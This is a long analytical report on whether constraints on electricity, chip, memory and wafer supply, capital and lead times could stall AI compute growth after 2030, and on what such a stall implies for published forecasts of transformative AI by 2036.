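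Developers can already split a training run between sites, as Google DeepMind has done across several campuses. Each site processes part of the data, and the sites then exchange updates to the model. Epoch estimated how much distance would limit the size of a run, using an 11,000 km loop of fibre linking data centres across the United States. Each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds, allowing at most about 240 million updates in 300 days. If each update covers 60 million tokens, the largest possible run is about 6×10^31 FLOP, far above the size expected in 2030.

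The capacity of the connections matters more. With a single high-end switch at each site, exchanging updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters takes about five seconds, which limits a training run to 3×10^28 FLOP. Epoch expected companies to install many faster switches and raise the limit to between 3×10^29 and 2×10^31 FLOP. Distributed training therefore makes it easier to use power wherever it is available, but it doesn't increase the total power available, and companies running many data centres for users and experiments will already be competing for the best sites.

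**Building abroad.** The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3,300 GW, and will use 30,700 TWh in 2027, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Average demand therefore grows by about 120 GW each year. Data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of demand growth to 2030 in the IEA's central projection, so AI could physically take much more of it.

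Planned projects outside the United States are still small compared with 500 GW. Those in the Middle East total almost 10 GW, including very large AI sites with ten times the region's existing data centre capacity. Southeast Asia has proposals for more than 6 GW, and the European Union wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Many of the largest projects are at an early stage, and the conflict in the Middle East has made that region riskier.

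Public opposition could also prevent AI companies from using power that is available. Mills reports that Goldman counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, 76 of them directly linked to local opposition. New York has stopped approving new data centres for now. Developers can move to other states or countries, but moving takes time and sends more projects to the places that still allow them.

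### What limits chip production

AI chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Lithography machines use light to print the circuits on each wafer. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. After the wafer is cut into chips, a process called advanced packaging joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that can supply data fast enough for AI. A shortage at any of these stages reduces the number of finished chips.

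The limiting stage has changed over time. Packaging was the main constraint when Epoch wrote its study in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to roughly 34,000 a month by the end of 2024, and planned to expand it by 60 percent a year through 2026. Packaging was still a constraint in 2025, but memory became scarcer in the second half of the year.

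The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and inventories fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory per processor package in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A new memory factory needs about two years to start production, so the shortage should last at least until the end of 2027.

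Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the available memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then. In *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the *AI 2027* scenario, Romeo Dean expected each H100-equivalent to need about 700 watts in 2026 and 550 in 2027. At those figures, 25 GW is about 36 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 45 million in 2027. Sales were about 13 million in 2025, so growth of 2.5x a year would mean 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027.

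By this rough calculation, memory supply could support the recent trend through 2026 but not 2027. The estimate could be wrong if memory makers produce more from their existing factories, or if chip designers use less memory per unit of compute. Recent output shows no clear sign of a limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that shipments of Google's AI chips through Broadcom reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with compute equivalent to 2 million H100s, double that of the previous quarter.

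Wafers are likely to replace memory as the main limit by about 2030, because AI chips can't keep taking a growing share of the most advanced production. In 2023 they used at most 3 percent of TSMC's two leading production lines. Dean estimated that the share would be no more than about 40 percent in 2027 even if AI chip production doubled every year. If the share did reach 40 percent that year, and the number of AI chips then grew 1.65x a year while wafer capacity grew 15 percent, AI would need 57 percent of the wafers in 2028, 82 percent in 2029 and more than the entire supply in 2030.

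Phone makers and other customers would probably give up chipmaking capacity only at high prices, so growth in AI compute could slow before AI uses all of that capacity. Epoch's most optimistic case, in which AI took all of TSMC's advanced production from 2024 on, would have allowed about ten times as much AI compute as its main estimate. Once AI has taken over the existing capacity, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as TSMC and its rivals build new factories and ASML supplies the machines.

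New factories add capacity slowly. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending rose 15 percent a year, but its wafer capacity rose only 8 percent a year. Epoch applied the same relationship to spending growth of 50 percent a year and calculated that wafer capacity could grow 27 percent a year. Dean similarly expected wafer limits to slow growth in the number of AI chips after 2027, from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x.

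### More chips and better chips

Dean forecast that chip output would grow about 2.2x a year, with more production contributing 1.65x and better chips 1.35x. On a logarithmic scale, more production accounts for nearly two thirds of that growth. The forecast has been slightly too low so far. Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but about 20 million had been sold, and new capacity has grown 2.5x a year instead of 2.2x. If chips improved as Dean expected, production must have grown about 1.85x a year.

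Wafer and power shortages would mainly slow growth in the number of chips. Compute could still grow if better chips did more computation with the same wafer area or the same power. But engineers can't count on improving both at the past rate indefinitely. Part of the past gain came from using less precise arithmetic, and developers can lower precision only so far. Shrinking transistors also improves chips less than it used to.

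The IEA assumes a much sharper slowdown before 2030 than Dean does. In its central case, annual shipments of AI chips rise only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17 percent a year, and companies add around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. This forecast looks too low given the recent growth in chip sales. But the IEA's figures follow the IT industry's projections, so suppliers may be planning for much less growth than AI companies want.

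### Room to take a larger share

The leading AI companies can get more compute without total supply growing, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab probably used another 15 percent or so. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller AI developers, image and audio models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

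OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. An AI company that wants a larger share therefore has to outbid other customers or persuade the owners to use less. Rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic sought more capacity.

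Some of these deals only move compute between leading companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. The deal helps Anthropic grow but doesn't increase the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

If these three companies' compute kept growing 4x a year and the world's grew 3x, as in the illustration at the start of this report, they would hold 80 percent of the total around the start of 2030. They are unlikely to reach that share, because Google and Meta also want to build leading models and earn much of their money from advertising systems that run on AI chips. Reallocation can therefore offset a slowdown in total supply for a few years, but most of the benefit would come before 2031.

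### Growth rates for 2031 to 2036

The table gives estimates, as of December 2026, of how fast each limit would let the world's AI compute grow. They assume that companies want to keep expanding and can pay for it. Chips improve 1.35x a year, in both efficiency and performance per unit of wafer area.

| Limit | Growth in compute per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.5x to 1.8x | AI has 100 GW worldwide in 2030, then gets between a tenth and a half of the yearly growth in world electricity use |
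| Advanced wafers | 1.4x to 1.7x | AI already uses nearly all of them in 2030, and capacity grows 5 to 27 percent a year |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1.5x to 2.2x | Output grows 45 to 60 percent a year, and memory per unit of compute either stays constant or falls as chips improve |

If AI took half of the world's growth in electricity supply, it would gain an average of 60 GW a year. That would support about 86 GW of new data centres each year, running at 70 percent of capacity, and AI capacity would rise from 100 GW to a little over 600 GW in six years. Power for AI would grow about 1.35x a year and compute 1.8x. If AI took a tenth of the growth in electricity supply, its power would grow 1.13x a year and compute 1.5x.

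The wafer estimate applies to new chips rather than the total stock. If sales grew 2.5x a year until 2030 and 1.6x a year afterward, the stock would grow about 26-fold by the end of 2036, compared with 17-fold if the stock also grew 1.6x a year. AI chip production could also grow faster than the table suggests if it used only 40 percent of advanced wafers in 2030. Taking the rest over six years would multiply annual growth by almost 1.2, raising the top of the range from 1.7x to about 2x.

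The most likely result is compute growth of about 1.5x to 1.8x a year, or roughly 11-fold to 34-fold over six years. That is less than the 64-fold increase if growth slows to 2x a year, but more than the roughly 7.5-fold increase in a stall. Growth would come close to a stall only if AI's share of new electricity or wafers stayed near the bottom of these ranges, or if chips improved more slowly. For example, if chip efficiency improved only 1.2x a year, the range for electricity would fall to between 1.35x and 1.6x.

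The largest training run could grow faster than the world's total compute. If the leading companies' share of that total rose from 50 to 80 percent between 2030 and 2036, the annual growth factor of their compute would be about 1.08 times that of the total. Tripling the share of research compute used for final training runs over the same six years would multiply the largest run's annual growth factor by another 1.2. With total compute growing 1.6x a year, the largest run could still grow about 2x a year until 2036, though the companies could not repeat either step.

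## Capital and lengthening lead times

Investors also have to fund whatever compute growth the supply of power and chips allows after 2030. If compute grows 1.5x to 1.8x a year and a dollar buys 1.4x as much compute each year, spending has to rise 7 to 29 percent annually. Investors could provide less than that. Funding could also fall short before the physical limits take effect, because continuing the present trend to 2030 requires much steeper spending increases.

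OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is one of the largest known among AI developers. If compute per dollar grows 1.4x a year, OpenAI's spending has to grow about 2.9x a year (4/1.4) for its compute to grow 4x a year. The table extends the 2026 budget at three growth rates. It uses a world output of $120 trillion in 2026, growing 3 percent a year.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending per year | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2030 | First year above 1% of world output | First year above 3% |
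|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.9x | $410 billion | $3.3 trillion | 2030 | 2031 |
| 2.5x | 1.8x | $160 billion | $510 billion | 2032 | 2034 |
| 2x | 1.4x | $100 billion | $210 billion | 2036 | 2040 |

At the fastest rate, OpenAI alone would spend about $1.2 trillion in 2029, just under 1 percent of world output, and nearly 7 percent in 2031. That path would cost about $5.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030, six times the $856 billion OpenAI planned in its July presentation. If spending starts at $50 billion, it adds up to $856 billion over five years by growing about 1.65x a year, which would let compute grow about 2.3x a year.

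### Investment in steps

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that compute growth would slow well before spending reached such levels. Even an investor who is sure that more compute makes better AI doesn't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, and doing it all at once would cost at least a thousand times as much. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand perhaps tenfold, release a product and see what it earns before deciding whether to expand again.

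How long each step takes depends on the lead time, which runs from the decision to build computing capacity to the use of the models trained on it. Lead times get longer as the sums grow:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
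| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A company can reserve a thousand rented chips within days, but a supplier needs months to deliver tens of thousands. Hundreds of thousands often need a new building, and a million or more can need over a gigawatt of power. Beyond that, existing factories can't make enough chips. Upgrading a factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for ASML's machines and then installing them, while a new one takes about three years to build, plus time for permits. As spending rises by four factors of ten, from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows from almost nothing to more than four years. Edelman and Ho therefore estimate that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a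 year.

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2x a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the estimated date moves to around 2035.

The delay reaches five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than a hundredfold increase, because it builds up with every decision to expand. A simple calculation comes close to the published dates. Suppose a 2.2x expansion takes one year at first, and each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time. On a logarithmic scale, 2.2x is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each expansion takes about a third of a year longer than the one before. OpenAI needs a little over five expansions. The fifth takes about two and a half years, and the total is about ten years, compared with just over five if every expansion took one year.

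In the same calculation, spending grows about sixfold between the end of 2030 and the end of 2036. With chips improving 1.4x a year, compute would grow nearly 50-fold, or about 1.9x a year. Longer lead times alone would therefore slow compute growth without stopping it.

Edelman and Ho have doubts about the size of the effect. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, though a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge returns without waiting for a product. They also think each tenfold increase could plausibly add four months instead of eight, although elsewhere they use a year. In the simple calculation, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2034, and four months in about 2032. Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can build a data centre quickly,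 but weak evidence about chip factories, because xAI bought chips that existing factories could already make.

Spending in 2026 was well above their projection. They estimated OpenAI's compute spending at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, so the $50 billion for 2026 is nearly four times as much, rather than the 2.2 times they projected. Some construction is also ahead of the schedule they projected. They expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but it should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

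The largest companies also order the next step before seeing returns on the last one. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030 and about the same amount in later years. Ordering this far ahead lets suppliers start on the next site before the last one has earned anything, so the delays partly overlap. It also means spending will continue past 2030, provided the companies can still pay.

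### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov extrapolated from the cost of the largest training systems. One with 100,000 H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the site in Abilene, Texas, planned for OpenAI in 2026, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of about 2.35x a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable by then.

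Nesov calculated that the computing power of AI training systems might grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, or 3.55x a year. Without bigger budgets, growth falls to 1.4x a year, and Nesov calculated that another 2,000-fold increase would then take 22 years, until about 2050. Budgets could keep growing if a transformative commercial success before about 2029 gave investors a reason to increase them.

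Commenters disputed the size of the slowdown. One estimated from chip production that compute could still grow about 1.56x a year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Another pointed out that much of the price of a training system is Nvidia's profit, which competition could reduce. Nesov replied that profits make up at most about 60 percent of the cost, so removing them would save 2.8 years out of 22.

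Those 2.8 years matter little for a date in 2050 but a lot for one in 2036. Cutting the cost of compute by 60 percent lets a company buy 2.5 times as much for the same money. If the cost fell that much during a six-year stall, compute would grow about 19-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

The largest single sites are already falling behind Nesov's path. The $140 billion system on that path in 2028 would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, four times what Hyperion should have in January of that year. A company could still assemble such a system from several sites.

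### Revenue and borrowing in 2026

Anthropic's accounts are some of the best public evidence on whether a large enough commercial success is under way. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, twelve times that of a year before, and most of it came from customers paying for the tokens they used (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Revenue grew 45 percent from the previous quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). That is a marked slowdown from the three quarters before, when revenue roughly doubled every quarter on average, but it is still equivalent to growth of 4.4x a year.

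Anthropic's costs also rose, and it returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion. That is more than twice the almost $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, so compute alone cannot explain the loss.

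The companies that own the data centres have more money, but they are using it up. Fitzgerald finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, an increase of about 37 percent. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, the capacity they buy would roughly double in 2027, compared with recent growth of 2.5x a year.

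The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over the past twelve months, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). To spend another $270 billion in 2027, the four would have to earn over $200 billion more from their businesses, use their savings or raise outside money. Meta already raises some outside money through joint projects. It is paying a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will then lease them.

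Shareholders have begun to object to AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, although revenue from Google Cloud had more than doubled. Slow growth in its search business was part of the reason, so the fall can't be attributed to AI spending alone. Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle still looks right for these four companies, but weaker for smaller ones.

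### From shortage to falling rents

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand for computing capacity still exceeded supply in late October. The company's capital spending was lower than analysts had predicted, and she said this was because other companies had delivered capacity late.

Rents for AI chips then began to fall. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. In an index of actual deals, rents for Nvidia's B300 fell 24 percent from mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

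Rents for the B200 have fallen about 9 percent since early November, but so far this looks more like the end of a shortage than a collapse in demand. By Parekh's figures, rents are still 48 percent higher than in late August. Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent over the same period while its revenue kept rising. If those prices are typical of what its customers pay, the customers must be buying roughly twice as many tokens.

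However, JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which could leave more chips for American customers. If the added supply lowers rents, an AI company with a fixed budget can use more compute. But lower rents also reduce the income of the indebted firms that bought the chips, and lenders will take that into account before financing more data centres.

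### SemiAnalysis's November forecast

On 13 November, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on accelerators (AI chips) in 2030 to $923 billion. The forecast is part of its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, a spreadsheet it sells to institutions. The previous forecast was $1.531 trillion, according to TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, a Chinese news report. SemiAnalysis had published the previous version only 11 days earlier, according to 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026).

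| Year | Previous forecast | November forecast | Growth on the year before, in the November forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $392 billion | $392 billion | |
| 2027 | About $770 billion | $627 billion | 60% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | 21% |
| 2029 | About $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | 5% |
| 2030 | $1.531 trillion | $923 billion | 16% |

The old figures for 2027 and 2029 follow from the reported cuts of 19 and 41 percent.

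SemiAnalysis gave more weight to money than to construction problems. The leading AI companies had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, and lenders and shareholders had become more cautious about projects not backed by a large cloud company. The American midterm elections also delayed 5.8 GW of data centres due in late 2027 and early 2028.

Spending in the new forecast grows only about 14 percent a year from 2027 to 2030, and nearly stalls in 2029. On this forecast, investors would slow compute growth before 2030, earlier than the claim about a stall assumes. If spending grows 14 percent a year and each dollar buys 1.4x more compute each year, compute purchases would grow about 1.6x a year, which is within the range that power and wafer supplies are likely to allow after 2030.

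SemiAnalysis cut its 2030 forecast for the total area of silicon in accelerators by only 15 percent, compared with 40 percent for spending. In the forecast, silicon area grows 57 percent in 2029 while spending grows 5 percent, so buyers pay a third less for each unit of area. If each unit also does 1.2x as much computation, compute sales grow about 1.9x that year. A stall in spending would therefore have a milder effect on compute as long as chip prices kept falling this fast. They can't do so for long, because part of the fall comes from lower profits at Nvidia and cheaper memory.

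Nvidia accounts for most of the cut. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of the company's computing revenue by 22 percent for 2027 and 66 percent for 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The 66 percent is a reduction from the previous forecast, not from today's sales, although *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (马, 2026) presents it as a possible fall in demand for Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis also expects Nvidia to charge about $118,000 instead of $191,000 for Feynman Next, a later generation of chips.

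A forecast that drops 40 percent in 11 days deserves some caution, whichever version is closer. The new figure for 2030 is still higher than the roughly $800 billion in TechInsights' *Narrative* (January 2026). Industry forecasts have also tended to be too low. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* cites a 2022 forecast that the whole semiconductor market would reach $1 trillion in 2030, and the consultancy now expects $1.79 trillion in 2026. SemiAnalysis's model stops at 2030, so it doesn't estimate spending in the years when the stall would happen.

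### How revenue feeds investment

AI companies pay for compute with revenue and investors' money. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute spending was about 60 percent of its revenue. If that share stays constant, spending can grow only as fast as revenue. Revenue would have to rise about 30 percent every quarter for compute to grow 4x a year, or about 16 percent for compute to grow 2.5x. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth of 45 percent is well above both rates, but it would be hard to sustain because a company that spent $1.2 trillion on compute in 2029 would need about $2 trillion of revenue at the same ratio.

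AI companies can spend more than they earn for a while because outside investors expect revenue to catch up. More compute helps a company train better models and serve more customers, which brings in more revenue and makes the next round easier to finance. This process can also reverse, with slower revenue growth reducing investment even while revenue is rising quickly. When growth in new revenue slowed, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of the compute AI companies would add to an amount their revenue could realistically cover. Most investors, whose expectations decide whether projects get financing, are less optimistic about that revenue than SemiAnalysis is. A funding stall is therefore more likely in a world where AI has disappointed.

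Even flat spending requires a lot of revenue. Google's servers generally have a useful life of six years, and a company that spends $1 trillion every year will eventually have to write off about $1 trillion every year. To break even, it needs at least that much revenue, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. Bank estimates quoted in *Don't Look Up*, a critical newsletter, apparently put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on the three largest clouds at $197 billion in 2027. The rest would have to come from other customers and from businesses such as advertising.

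If they didn't, spending would fall instead of levelling off. Suppose the world's stock of compute has been growing 2.5x a year and spending on new chips suddenly halves. If chips improve 1.4x a year and none are retired, the stock would still grow about 1.4x in the first year and at a similar rate afterwards. If spending levelled off instead, growth would take several years to slow to that rate.

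### Government money

A government could keep paying after private investors stopped, because it might want AI for military or political reasons and wouldn't need a commercial return. Edelman and Ho mention an "AI Manhattan Project" as a way to shorten lead times by spending heavily in advance.

A government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be too small to replace private investment in AI. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American output. The same share today would be around $130 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four largest data-centre owners expect to spend in 2026. To replace private investment on the scale likely in 2027, the United States would have to spend about 3 percent of its output, roughly what it spends on defence. It could afford that, but Congress would have to give AI a priority comparable to that of the armed forces.

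Money cannot easily shorten lead times. A programme that began in 2031 could quickly buy existing chips from private owners, but this would give one project more compute without increasing the world's total. A new chip factory started that year would take four to five years to produce its first chips, so they would arrive in 2035 or 2036, leaving little time to train and use a model before the end of 2036.

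## Whether a stall after 2030 would be enough

A stall that begins in 2031 cannot undo anything that happened before it. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 therefore has one part that the stall affects and one part that it doesn't:

P(by 2036) = p + (1 − p) × q

A stall after 2030 would lower only q, the probability that transformative AI arrives in 2031 to 2036 if it has not arrived earlier. If p is the probability that it arrives by the end of 2030, the probability that it arrives by the end of 2036 is below ten percent only if p is below ten percent and q is below (0.10 − p)/(1 − p).

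| p | q must be below | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| 8% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% or more | No value is low enough | |

A forecaster who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 12 percent cannot put the chance by 2036 below 10 percent, whatever happens to compute after 2030. A forecaster who starts at 5 percent can stay below 10 percent only if the stall leaves less than a 1 percent chance in each later year.

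A stall in compute growth cannot change a median forecast that falls before the stall begins. In *Comments on AI 2027*, for example, a critic called it implausible that the scenario's timelines model had compute still growing 2.35x a year after 2028 and algorithms improving 1.5x a year. The modeller replied that other rates would hardly change the median forecast, but agreed that such doubts justify a long tail, with a 90th percentile later than 2050.

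### A requirement spread over twelve orders of magnitude

A forecaster who has little idea how much effective compute transformative AI needs might spread the probability evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude above the level at the end of 2026. If effective compute then grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030, close to the 10.7x that Astral Codex Ten estimated for recent years, it will cover four of the twelve orders, so p is 33 percent.

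| Growth in effective compute after 2030 | Orders of magnitude covered, 2031 to 2036 | q | P(by 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x a year (1 order) | 6 | 75% | 83% |
| 2.5x a year (0.4 orders) | 2.4 | 30% | 53% |
| 1.6x a year (0.2 orders) | 1.2 | 15% | 43% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 33% |

The middle two rows, where effective compute grows 2.5x and 1.6x a year, are a fair range for a stall. Chips alone would raise compute by about 1.4x a year, so algorithms would still improve 1.8x a year in the first case but only 1.13x in the second. Under the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress eventually slows to about 1.4x a year in a stall, which puts growth in effective compute between the two rows, at 1.9x. A stall on this scale lowers the forecast by 30 to 40 percentage points but still leaves it at more than four times the threshold.

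A less certain forecaster might spread the probability over a wider range of compute requirements, but this does surprisingly little to make transformative AI by 2036 unlikely. At the slowest positive rate in the table, effective compute grows by 5.2 orders of magnitude by 2036. An evenly spread distribution would have to span more than 52 orders to put less than ten percent of its probability in that interval. Even the wide range of Cotra's biological anchors, from the lowest estimate for a human lifetime to the highest for evolution, spans only 28 orders, from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

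The case that a stall after 2030 would make transformative AI by 2036 unlikely is stronger if we are confident that the next few orders of magnitude of compute won't be enough. The table below keeps the distribution twelve orders of magnitude wide but moves its lower end above today's level.

| Orders of magnitude ruled out | Growth continues | 2.5x a year after 2030 | 1.6x a year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
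| 0 | 83% | 53% | 43% |
| 2 | 67% | 37% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 33% | 3% | 0% |

A forecaster who rules out four orders of magnitude of compute is sure that nothing companies can train by 2030 will be transformative. Even then, only the harsher stall lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2036 to ten percent. If the forecaster rules out six orders of magnitude, either stall is enough to make transformative AI by 2036 unlikely.

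Nobody has good grounds for ruling out exactly that much, so a bell curve may be more realistic. If the median requirement is nine orders of magnitude above today's level, with a standard deviation of three, the chance of transformative AI is 5 percent by 2030 and 63 percent by 2036 if growth continues. The 2036 figure falls to 19 percent in the milder stall and to just over 10 percent in the harsher one. The claim is true only if the distribution is roughly like this one, which puts the requirement very high. Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and if algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, that is equivalent to around 4×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Nine orders of magnitude more is about 4×10^38, several hundred times the middle of Cotra's distribution. Someone could reasonably believe that, but they would have to be more pessimistic about the requirement than Cotra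 was in 2020, even though AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected in the six years since.

### What the published forecasts imply

Cotra's original model comes closest to fitting the claim. It put the probability of transformative AI at about 8 percent by 2030 and 17 percent by 2036, which implies a chance of about 10 percent that it arrives by 2036 if it hasn't arrived by 2030. A stall would have to cut that chance to about 2 percent to bring the total probability by 2036 down to about 10 percent.

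The model's own inputs suggest a smaller cut. In the model, compute grows 1.9x a year and algorithms improve about 1.3x, for a combined 2.5x. In a stall, compute would grow 1.4x a year and the combined rate would be 1.8x, so six years would bring as much progress as four years at the original rate. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 would then fall to about what the model originally gave for 2034, roughly 14 percent.

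In one well-known forecast, with four years added for the economic effects, a stall would lower the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from just under 11 percent to between 9 and 10 percent. The claim is arguably right for that forecast, but only because the probability was already so close to the threshold for "unlikely" that a drop of about one percentage point would cross it. With today's rate of algorithmic progress, the same model would start from a much higher probability.

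In her 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2026, 15 percent by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. 2026 has nearly passed, and ruling out arrival by then leaves about 6 percent by 2030 and 28 percent by 2036. A later stall could therefore in principle be enough. It would have to cut q, the chance of arrival by 2036 given none by 2030, from 24 percent to under 5.

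But this depends on the small increase between 2026 and 2030, which several readers of the post found odd. One suggested 5 percent for 2026 instead of 10. With that change, the chance by 2030 is 10.5 percent, and no stall after 2030 can be enough. A forecast can cross the threshold because of a number its author chose quickly, which is a reason not to read too much into cases close to it.

By then, Cotra was also using a less demanding definition of transformative AI. She counted AI that could automate most machine-learning research, enough to speed up AI progress many times over, because she expected the economic effect to follow quickly. A forecast of that effect itself would have a smaller share of its probability before 2031.

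The other forecasts in Epoch AI's review, which date from early 2023 or before, mostly fall well to one side of the threshold:

| Forecast | By 2030 | Could a stall after 2030 be what brings it below 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | No, it reaches 10% only in 2044 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | No, it reaches 10% only in 2042 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | No, it reaches 10% only in 2060 |
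| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 12% | No, too much comes before 2031 |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | 28% | No, too much comes before 2031 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 29% | No, too much comes before 2031 |

The first three take an outside view. Semi-informative priors, for example, treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next ones are to succeed. If each calendar year counts as one attempt, the calculation doesn't include compute, so a stall wouldn't change the result. These forecasts put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below ten percent even without a stall.

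Forecasts from the surveys and forecasting groups need the same correction for elapsed time as Cotra's. Metaculus gave 10 percent by 2025, and removing that probability lowers its figure for 2030 from 29 to 21 percent, still twice the threshold. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 10 percent by 2029 and 12 percent by 2030, so the correction could well bring their p below ten percent. They would then be in the small group for whom a stall could determine whether transformative AI by 2036 is unlikely.

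Epoch AI's Direct Approach put the probability of transformative AI by 2030 at 57 percent. Even corrected for the years since 2023, that figure would have to fall by a factor of five before a stall after 2030 could matter.

### An Automated Coder and what comes after it

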